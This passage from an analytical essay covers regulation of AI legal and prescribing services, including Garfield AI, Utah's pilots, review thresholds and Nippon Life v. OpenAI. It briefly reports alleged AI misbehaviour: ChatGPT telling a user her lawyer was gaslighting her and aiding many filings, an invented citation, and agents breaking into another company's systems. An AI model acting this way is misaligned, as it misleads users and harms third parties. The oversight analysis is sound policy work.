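Bonardi and Branting propose that, after a system opens to the public, the provider compare users' queries with the benchmark and tell the certifier if the two differ significantly. They leave the method to future work, but the provider could detect many changes with simple counts. If 5 percent of the benchmark cases mentioned a rent subsidy, then about 20 of 400 tenants in a month should mention one, and the count would usually fall between 11 and 29. If 40 did, the certifier should ask whether the benchmark still resembles the queries the system receives.

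Somebody also has to watch for changes in the statutes and court rules behind each certified task. Comparing queries won't reveal these changes, because tenants will ask the same questions after the legislature changes a notice period. The certifier should do some of this monitoring itself, since a provider that reports drift may have to pay for another test.

### Garfield AI

The best-known licensed AI legal service is Garfield AI, a firm that helps businesses in England recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized it in May 2025.

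Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes an AI system that pursues unpaid invoices. The client uploads the invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and whether the debtor is solvent, and advises whether there is a claim. It then drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the system can issue a claim, respond to the defense and prepare the papers for trial.

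The SRA does not let Garfield propose case law, because a language model might invent it. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The client also has to approve each step, which is a useful check on facts such as the invoice amount, but most clients couldn't tell whether Garfield had the time limit right.

Accounts differ on whether lawyers check the work. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) describes Garfield as preparing claims "without any human lawyer involvement". According to its founder, the litigator Philip Young, he was monitoring all the documents at launch and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once confident in their quality. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reports that Young said in April 2026 that a lawyer checks any document a language model has helped to create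 before the firm issues it. Young's account is more reliable because it is first-hand, and it means that Garfield's riskiest documents are not examples of autonomous practice.

Young also told Thomas that lawyers seldom need to change anything and that human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Young may be right, since student reviewers in the debt-judgment trial made some of the AI's correct answers wrong. But reviewers who rarely find mistakes may stop looking carefully, and would then make few changes even to bad drafts. Garfield could test for this by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many its lawyers catch.

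The SRA authorized a second such firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy works on immigration cases. It applies fixed rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria and flags questions of judgment, such as whether an applicant is credible, for a human. Lawyers can check fixed rules in advance, but the lawyer Sönke Lund warned in Thomas' article that such a system may not detect when a case falls under an exception missing from its rules. It would then treat a hard case as an easy one, as a faulty query classifier might.

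### What one court win is worth

In 2026 Garfield's client Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, won £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court. Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that the defendant had solicitors and a barrister, while Taquidir paid Garfield about £400. Garfield prepared the claim, the reply to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle.

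A human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case and cross-examined witnesses at the three-hour trial. The case depended on whether there was an oral agreement and what its terms were, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, so it probably mattered a lot whom the judge believed. The judgment is unreported. The win is good evidence that documents prepared by Garfield can support a claim through a contested trial, but weak evidence that Garfield could do without its lawyers. Nobody can tell how much the drafting contributed to the win, compared with the strength of the claim and the barrister's work.

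The firm's wider record is hard to interpret because some debtors might have paid after any formal letter. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that the firm started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year, or about £830 per claim. A regulator deciding whether to end lawyer review would learn more from how many drafts lawyers corrected and how many claims failed because of a fault in the papers.

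In the United States, Utah and Arizona have opened legal services to new kinds of provider, including technology-based businesses. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorizing AI-enabled firms. Utah's program takes complaints through a form on its website, while Ontario's requires each provider to run its own complaints process under the regulator's oversight. A central form makes it easier to spot the same fault affecting many people. But a low number of complaints doesn't show that a service is safe, because people who don't know their advice was wrong have no reason to complain. If one harmed client in 20 complains, five complaints mean about 100 people were harmed.

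### Utah's experiments in medicine

Utah has gone further with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company and one product, provided the agency that regulates the field also signs. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says pilots start under supervision, which is lifted based on evidence rather than on a set schedule.

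Legion Health has an agreement to renew psychiatric prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Nolla Health's AI can write new prescriptions for mild acne, but only for creams and similar treatments applied to the skin. It must turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The Nolla figures below come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

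| Pilot | Physician reviews before release | Physician reviews afterward | Long-term checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health, renewals | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

The office's description of pilots like Nolla's is stricter in some respects. At first, two physicians approve every prescription. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95 percent agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases. Later audits cover at least 10 percent of cases each month.

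The number of cases matters as much as the percentage. Legion could have four disagreements in its first 250 requests and still exceed 98 percent agreement, but the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 would lower that upper limit to about 1.6 percent. For Nolla, even after 100 patients without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 3 percent. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it is more than twice the limit for the eviction service.

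Doctronic, which also renews prescriptions, could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed the agreement to require 250 for each group of medications. Otherwise, the system could have left the first phase for a drug it had hardly handled because of its long record with blood pressure pills. An eviction service should likewise have to earn permission separately for each type of issue, such as defective notices or landlords' failure to make repairs.

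On April 20, 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated the next day. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello had also objected that the public knew little about the system's performance, that the state planned no independent evaluation, and that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability.

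The pilot continued with changes. Slides from the State of Utah list a third-party evaluation and clearer liability terms. They also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that its mistakes were mostly on the side of caution. Comparing the AI's agreement rate with the physicians' own is a sensible way to allow for reasonable disagreement. But the state should have arranged the independent evaluation before the pilot opened, because by April there was too little evidence for critics to judge the system or for supporters to defend it.

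### What counts as meaningful review

On November 24, 2026, the Utah office posted draft legislation on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows a protocol approved in writing, and a provider reviews the case only after the system has acted. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

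Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges each output for the person it concerns and is free to alter or refuse it before the patient sees it. The draft excludes five practices:

- checking only a sample of outputs;
- checking an output after the patient has received it;
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
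- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

A legal version of this definition would prevent a firm from claiming that a lawyer reviews its letters when the lawyer reads one in fifty or signs drafts unread. The exclusion for overloaded reviewers is the most useful part and the hardest to enforce. A lawyer who must approve 60 eviction answers in four hours has four minutes for each, which is enough to check a date but not to look into how the landlord announced a rent increase. A regulator could require firms to record how long lawyers spend on each draft, though a lawyer can leave a document open without reading it.

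The draft would allow directive and integrated autonomous systems, which work without meaningful review, but only under an agreement with the state. No agreement could waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls such a system, including its developer, would be liable as a health care provider. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases in its second phase. Under the draft, that would count as monitoring rather than review.

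### What carries over to law

Utah's limits on scope, counts of supervised cases and return to full review would all work for legal services. Its rule on handing cases to humans would work too. Companies must treat handing over a case as the system working correctly, and their agreements must ensure that they gain nothing by handing over fewer cases.

Some protections in medicine have no close legal equivalent. When Doctronic's AI approves a prescription renewal, a pharmacist still receives it and can send it to a physician. A court clerk may reject the wrong form but won't tell a tenant that their answer omits the best defense. The Utah Office of AI Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves the right of people who are "physically harmed" to sue. An agreement for legal AI would have to protect people who lose a home, money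 or a claim.

The biggest difference is how long mistakes take to appear. A patient who reacts badly to an acne cream will probably notice within weeks. A defective will may cause no trouble until the client dies, and a false statement on an immigration form may surface only when the person applies for citizenship years later. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 wills in a year, 20 of them have a fatal defect, and 1 percent of the clients die that year. A 12-month pilot would reveal an average of 0.2 defects, with about an 82 percent chance of revealing none.

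Regulators should therefore begin with work whose results appear quickly. Evictions are a reasonable choice in this respect, despite the high stakes, because a missed deadline can lead to a default judgment within weeks and the landlord's lawyer has a strong incentive to point out a flaw in the tenant's answer. For wills, waiting for complaints would be useless, and lawyers would have to keep reading a large random sample of finished documents.

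### Stages for the eviction service

The eviction service could begin with full review and move on when it meets conditions that the regulator has fixed in advance.

| Lawyer's role | Condition for reducing review |
|---|---|
| Reads every answer before the tenant receives it | 380 tenants with no more than one unsafe draft |
| Reads every answer by the end of the next court day | 3,000 tenants with no late filing dates and no more than 27 other unsafe answers |
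| Reads 100 answers a month, chosen at random, and investigates every complaint | None; sampling continues as long as the service operates |

These numbers support the 1.25 percent limit on unsafe answers and the limit of one late filing date per 1,000 tenants. Reading answers just after the tenant receives them isn't meaningful review under Utah's definition, but it still protects people. The service accepts only tenants who received their papers no more than five court days ago, so a lawyer who finds a mistake the next day has about four court days to help correct it.

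### When to suspend permission

In Utah's acne pilot and others like it, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. Filing this report pauses the AI's independent work and returns every case to physician review. The state can also end an agreement at any time. Bonardi and Branting call for monitoring and prompt responses to complaints, but the steps they list don't include withdrawing a certificate. Their scheme needs rules for when and how to do that.

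| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One late filing date, invented authority or false statement in a tenant's name | Lawyers review all similar cases before release until the developer finds and fixes the cause |
| Five or more unsafe answers in a monthly sample of 100 | Lawyers review every case before release |
| A new model, or a change in the law behind a task | Lawyers review the affected work before release until it passes a new test |
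| Many users with problems the test didn't cover | The service stops accepting those problems |
| A concealed error, missing report or lapsed insurance | The service stops taking new cases |

A single serious error is enough to trigger a response because the service has probably made the same mistake for other tenants. The developer should search its records for those tenants that day.

The monthly sample catches gradual decline, but slowly. Five unsafe answers in a sample of 100 trigger the alarm. A service exactly at the 1.25 percent limit would reach that number less than once in 100 months, so false alarms would be rare. But if its true rate rose to 5 percent, the alarm would go off in only 56 percent of months. With 300 tenants a month, the service would give about 15 unsafe answers in each month the problem continued. Lawyers should therefore read more than the usual sample after any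 important change.

Returning to full review works only if lawyers are available. At 15 minutes per answer, reviewing answers for 300 tenants a month would take 75 hours of lawyers' time. A regulator that allowed the service because a county had too few lawyers can't count on finding enough of them in an emergency. The developer should have to keep lawyers on call, at least for tenants whose cases are already open, since shutting the service down the day before a filing deadline could do as much harm as a wrong answer.

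Because some harms appear late, the regulator should require the developer to record which version of the system drafted each document and which version of the law it applied. If someone discovers a fault in a will, the developer could identify and warn every client whose will contains the same clause. The developer may have closed by then, so an independent body should hold a copy of the records, and the insurance should cover claims made after the service ends.

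## What the law on practicing without a license leaves open

An eviction service that met every threshold in the earlier sections would still have no license. No regulator in the United States appears to accept a test score as permission to practice law. In England, Garfield AI's authorization depends on named solicitors who are responsible for its work. Bonardi and Branting's exemption for certified systems is still only a proposal.

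Licensing laws mostly apply regardless of how good the work is. Illinois forbids anyone to practice without a license from the state's Supreme Court, so an unlicensed adviser breaks the law even if the advice is always right. The federal trial court in Chicago admits only members of a state bar, who must also be honest and of good moral character. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), which is suing OpenAI in that court, points out in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the bar exam, well above the usual pass mark, and that no state has admitted it to the bar.

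Passing a test could weaken a developer's legal position. A developer charged with unauthorized practice can argue that software has no legal skill and therefore can't practice law. The developer would find this hard to argue after publishing evidence that its service performs as well as housing lawyers.

US law has come closest to requiring a test through consumer protection law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC's final order, issued in early 2025, bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to prove it.

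A company can therefore already use a good test result to support an advertisement. But the order restricts what DoNotPay says about its product, and the FTC did not decide whether the company was practicing law. A chatbot that gave the same advice without calling itself a lawyer would not raise this advertising problem.

### An activity without a settled definition

The American Bar Association's model definition of practicing law dates from September 2002. Bonardi and Branting report that the task force behind it concluded in 2003 that it could not define the practice of law and that each state should write its own definition. In 2024, a New York State Bar Association task force on AI resorted to the adage "You know it when you see it." The *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law, calls the courts' tests "vague or conclusory."

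Illinois has one of the broader definitions of practicing law. Its Supreme Court held in 1933 that it includes preparing court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters. That would cover nearly everything the eviction service does, if a tenant who types into a website counts as a client. But the *Restatement* notes that many jurisdictions let nonlawyers represent people in small-claims and landlord-tenant tribunals.

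In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court, and leaves general legal advice open to anyone. A chatbot could tell a tenant that a notice is defective without its provider holding any license, but a company would need authorization to run the tenant's court case. This rule is easier to apply than the Illinois one, but it doesn't match the risk very closely, because someone who is given the wrong deadline can lose their home even though the answer counts only as advice.

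### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The Illinois lawsuit is among the first over whether a company practices law when its chatbot drafts court papers. It began with a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre, who had insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer stopped her benefits in November 2021, she sued, and they settled in January 2024. She gave up all her claims, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she couldn't bring it again.

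According to Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer a year later because she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case, claiming that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms.

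The court denied the motion on February 13, 2025. Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies the day before, and in March she added the insurer to it. The complaint lists 31 filings in the first case, including the motion to reopen, and 57 in the second, after we removed one duplicate. One filing cited a decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, but the volume and page it gave belong to an unrelated case about overtime pay. The insurer puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing. It is seeking that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that stops OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

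Most of this is allegation. According to the order quoted in the complaint, the judge in the first case found that the settlement was valid and that Dela Torre's "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen it. No court has found that ChatGPT wrote the filings, that it caused them, or that OpenAI practiced law. Dela Torre almost certainly used ChatGPT, since she described it in a court paper as a tool for people like her, but how much it wrote is less certain. Part of the complaint's evidence is stylistic, such as a scales-of-justice icon that appears both in her filings and in ChatGPT's output.

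The timeline in the complaint also raises a problem for the insurer. Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3, 2025, that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she consulted ChatGPT only after he replied on January 7. ChatGPT can't have given her the idea, though it may be the reason her objection grew into 88 court filings.

The insurer makes three legal claims. To prove interference with a contract, it must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. To prove abuse of process, it must show that there was an ulterior motive, that the court's procedures were used improperly, and that OpenAI is responsible for assisting. The third claim, unlicensed practice, requires neither knowledge nor a bad motive as the insurer presents it.

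*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) explains that Illinois has two statutes on unlicensed practice. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practicing law. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI under the Attorney Act, although the 1917 statute seems the more obvious one to use against a company. A ruling in OpenAI's favor might therefore mean only that the insurer chose the wrong statute.

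The remedy in the Attorney Act may also be a problem for the insurer's claim. The passage that the insurer quotes makes an unlicensed practitioner guilty of contempt of court, but does not mention damages for the other side in a lawsuit. Illinois's Supreme Court explained in 1841 that the licensing rule protected a client from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The insurer was never ChatGPT's client, and Dela Torre, who took its advice, is not suing.

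OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that the chatbot isn't a person and so has no legal skill to exercise. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments. OpenAI called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice".

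The insurer replied that a company is responsible for its tools and that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent. It alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and written about what they knew, which is hard to reconcile with its account of ChatGPT as a program that predicts words.

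OpenAI's two positions are more compatible than Kalish thinks, because a book of legal forms can help a litigant a great deal without knowing or intending anything. The claim that ChatGPT uses no legal skill is harder to believe. Even if the judge rejects that claim, the insurer would still have to connect OpenAI itself to this settlement. Software that scans millions of chats for abuse is weak evidence that anyone at the company knew about Dela Torre's chats.

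The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true. If the insurer defeats the motion, the ruling will mean that its claims are legally possible, and it will still have to prove them.

### Who is practicing when a chatbot drafts a brief

The user usually isn't practicing illegally, because people may represent themselves, but that right doesn't extend to whoever helps them. Kalish notes that if a friend without a license had given Dela Torre the same help, the friend would clearly have engaged in unauthorized practice. Dela Torre's right to represent herself, which OpenAI points to, is therefore a better defense for her than for OpenAI.

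If the provider is practicing, the law treats the company as acting through its software, much as a firm acts through its staff. This fits the eviction service well, because its developer chose the task, wrote the instructions, picked the forms and invited tenants to rely on the result. It fits a general chatbot less well, because the same program also writes recipes and its developer may never have thought about eviction. A broad ruling against OpenAI could make it illegal in Illinois for any chatbot to answer a tenant's question about a notice, even correctly. It might also threaten form-filling programs that courts recommend, unless judges distinguish fixed questions that a lawyer has checked from advice that a model writes for one person.

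The remaining possibility is that nobody is practicing law, and that a chatbot is legally closer to a self-help book. But unlike a book, a chatbot can read a lawyer's letter and draft a motion in response. If courts accept the comparison anyway, the licensing rules won't restrain any chatbot, however bad its advice.

That outcome would also undercut certification. If UPL rules don't apply, developers don't need an exemption from them and would have no legal reason to take the test, although some might still want the certificate for marketing. If the provider is practicing law, a certificate may be the only lawful way to run a service without lawyers. The ruling in the OpenAI case could matter more to the future of certification than any detail of how certifiers choose benchmarks.

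Holding the provider responsible makes the most sense when a company builds and sells a service to handle legal problems. The provider, unlike the tenant, can test the system, correct it and buy insurance.

### Who could certify a system or exempt it

Courts and legislatures share the power to grant an exemption, and the division differs between states. In Illinois the Supreme Court issues licenses, but the legislature passed the two statutes. A court rule that exempted certified systems might leave the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law in force. A statute that exempted them might be challenged on the ground that only the courts can control legal practice. A developer would be safest with both a court rule and a statute.

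Even a certificate from Illinois would not necessarily bind the federal court in Chicago. The insurer's complaint cites a 2003 decision in which a federal appeals court held that federal courts can discipline nonlawyers who practice before them without a license. Conversely, in *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a nonlawyer from preparing patent applications when federal rules allowed it. Congress could presumably open other federal proceedings to certified software in the same way, but it shows little sign of acting. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that a chief federal judge in California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI.

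Many states already exempt law students from the licensing requirement when they represent poor clients through law school clinics, and some tribunals accept lay representatives. These exemptions are an imperfect precedent for software that advises thousands of tenants at home, because a judge can question a student or lay representative and send them away.

Bar associations differ in how much power they have. California's legislature created the State Bar of California in 1927 as an arm of the state's Supreme Court, and the two still work closely together. In August 2025 the court asked the State Bar to consider AI agents, and the State Bar updated its guidance to cover them. The New York State Bar Association has less formal power. Its ethics guidelines, approved on October 31, 2026, advise lawyers but do not amend the state's rules of professional conduct, as Captain Compliance's *New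 York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) points out. The court system sets the binding rules, and it added its own rule on AI in March 2026, according to Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*.

The New York State Bar Association covers unauthorized practice and public-facing AI in a single guideline, which suggests that it sees chatbots for the public as a licensing problem as well as a supervision problem. Its stated aims are far from letting a tested system work alone. They include avoiding unauthorized practice and helping to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands" (quoted in Katz, 2026, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*).

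Other bar proposals from 2026 take a similar position. In August, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework on AI in the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* quotes the committee's view that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed Florida opinion that would go further. Under it, AI agents should never take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A Florida Bar committee is due to vote on the opinion in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

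A flat "never" is hard to reconcile with testing, since no result could change it. It makes sense for depositions, where a lawyer has to react to a witness and no established test exists. It is harder to defend for negotiations over a $500 deposit, where independent testers could compare the settlements that an agent and a lawyer obtain. These documents tell lawyers how to behave, though, and they may not bind a company that serves tenants without lawyers.

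### Who pays for a mistake

Malpractice law probably wouldn't cover certified systems, so their users would have to rely on contract law, consumer protection and perhaps product liability. Contract law may not help much when the provider tells users in its terms not to rely on the output. The FTC's case against DoNotPay helped customers only slightly, because the $193,000 settlement dealt with misleading claims and did not involve measuring what each person had lost through bad legal work.

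*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that when the insurer sued OpenAI in March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a more direct remedy, a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The bill's effect would depend largely on what counts as posing. If a disclaimer is enough to avoid it, a chatbot could include one and still give a tenant the same wrong deadline. If giving tailored advice counts, the bill would work like a UPL rule that users can enforce themselves, and developers of certified services would need an exemption from it too.

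The insurer's lawsuit would instead compensate the opponent, which has some appeal because somebody has to answer 88 filings and Dela Torre probably can't pay for that work. But an opponent's legal fees are a poor measure of harm, because a landlord also has to pay a lawyer when a tenant raises a good defense. A developer who feared having to pay those fees might stop helping tenants with strong cases as well as weak ones. It would be better to make providers liable to their own users for wrong advice and to let opponents sue only over filings that a court has found abusive.

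OpenAI argues that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Blaming the user is fair when they ignore a clear warning or invent facts, but less fair when a tenant follows the service's instructions exactly and files a day late because it miscounted the days. A developer who advertised that the service could work without a lawyer would have little excuse.

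### Whether the conversation stays private

Removing the attorney can also remove attorney-client privilege, which accuracy tests do not measure. When a tenant talks to a lawyer about a case, the privilege normally prevents the landlord from forcing either of them to reveal what they said. A chatbot company may promise in its privacy policy to keep conversations secret, but that promise does not create a legal privilege.

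According to the lawyer Bryan Hahm, a federal judge in a white-collar securities case held that the defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. Florida's proposed opinion would have lawyers warn clients that prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside AI provider may not be privileged.

The tenant in the eviction case might tell the service, "I got a letter about the increase in March but I threw it away." A lawyer would need to know this because it affects the defense, but if the landlord's lawyer later obtains the chat, the landlord could use it to win the case. Dela Torre allegedly uploaded a letter from her own lawyer, and a client who shows legal advice to an outsider may lose the privilege for the advice as well as for the chat.

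Some protection may remain under the US work-product doctrine, which shields material that a party prepares for a lawsuit and can cover people who represent themselves. Courts haven't settled how far it covers chats with an AI system, and it wouldn't help someone asking for general advice before any dispute has begun.

A legislature could extend attorney-client privilege to certified services and forbid their providers to reuse what tenants disclose. Without such a law, a law office has an advantage over a technology company running the same software, because the office can argue that the software assists its lawyers and that privilege therefore applies. Until the law changes, a regulator should require an unsupervised service to tell tenants, before the first question, that the landlord might be able to obtain the conversation.

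### Whom a court or bar can discipline

The law is fairly clear for lawyers, who remain fully accountable for work they do with AI, as Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) emphasizes. Courts can also act quickly when they dislike how a lawyer uses it. EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* describes an attorney who typed prompts into a phone during a hearing and paused for replies as the judge asked questions. The judge changed the courtroom guidelines to forbid this.

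Nobody can discipline a model the way they can discipline a lawyer. A suspended lawyer loses income and reputation, and fear of that makes other lawyers careful. Techdirt suggests that a fully autonomous AI might someday have to take the bar exam and be accountable to clients as lawyers are. Holding a model accountable would be harder than having it pass the exam, because it has no livelihood to lose, and suspending one version achieves little if the provider releases another next month.

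Any penalty therefore has to fall on the company or on people within it. A court could hold the company in contempt or forbid it to serve the state's residents, which is what the insurer wants in Illinois. A certifier could withdraw the company's certificate. England's approach of naming particular solicitors is stronger in one respect, because a person whose own license is at risk has a reason to object when colleagues want to launch too early. A US regulator could adopt this approach by requiring each certified service to name a lawyer who is responsible for how the system works but doesn't have to read every answer.

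A judge can also sanction an unrepresented litigant for citing invented cases in a filing, even if a chatbot supplied them. If a tenant used a certified service as instructed, it would be fairer for the judge to excuse the tenant and report the error to the certifier, but no general rule requires this.

### Services that cross borders

Each state licenses its own lawyers, but people can use a chatbot in any state. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, but the insurer argues that the company practiced law in Illinois because it helped an Illinois resident with cases in an Illinois court. The user and the court are usually in the same state, but they don't have to be. A tenant might leave a Sacramento apartment, move in with a relative in Nevada and ask a Texas company's chatbot how to answer the California lawsuit.

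For an eviction, the state whose court is hearing the case has the best claim to decide, because its deadlines and forms determine whether the advice is right. The service can also identify that state more easily than the tenant's location, since the court's name is on the papers. But Nevada might still regard advice to someone in Nevada as practicing law there. Until states agree to recognize each other's certificates, a developer can't be sure that one is enough.

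Bonardi and Branting want a common framework that each jurisdiction adapts to its own law. That could save developers from proving their privacy and security measures separately in every state, though each state would still need its own test of eviction law. The New York City committee's national framework could also end up differing by state, as the American Bar Association's model rules do. Almost every state has adopted those rules in some form, but with different wording.

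The European Union's single statute on AI, the AI Act, largely leaves this question open. It places heavy duties on uses that it classes as high-risk, including requirements for accuracy and human oversight. Those uses include systems that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for settling disputes outside court, but not systems that advise the people in the case. A chatbot that helps a tenant in Madrid would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, although its provider would have to make clear that the tenant is dealing with a machine. It is a little odd that the stricter rules cover judges' tools, since a judge can spot a bad suggestion far more easily than a tenant can. Each country's own law determines who may give legal advice.

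### Protection and access

The case for keeping UPL rules strict is that people can't judge legal advice for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) defends licensing as a way to maintain standards and protect the public from abuse and fraud. If the allegations are true, Dela Torre is a good example of someone misjudging legal advice. Her lawyer had given her the correct answer, but a chatbot persuaded her to distrust him, so having more advice left her worse off.

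Reformers reply that most people in her position have no lawyer. Bonardi and Branting argue that trying to provide a legal professional for everyone "has not worked, is not working, and will not work". Strict rules also don't keep people from using AI. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. The New York State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026), which followed a statewide survey and a public hearing, examines how AI could help low-income people with civil legal problems. So the association wants humans to keep making legal decisions, but it also hopes AI will reach people whom lawyers don't.

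History gives some support to both sides. Kalish recounts that many states once let almost anyone practice law. An 1842 New Hampshire statute gave the right to every citizen over 21. Early restrictions in Illinois aimed to protect clients from incompetent representatives, but by the late 1800s lawyers also faced competition from corporations that did legal work. The rules that now apply to chatbots grew out of both the concern for clients and the concern about competition.

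Repealing the rules for software would help careful and careless developers equally, and a tenant couldn't tell them apart. Enforcing the rules against every chatbot would cut off correct answers along with wrong ones, and would be very difficult when the same program runs on a billion phones. An exemption for tested services avoids both problems only if the state still acts against untested services marketed as a replacement for a lawyer. Otherwise a developer could skip the test, avoid the cost of insurance and charge tenants less than its certified competitor.
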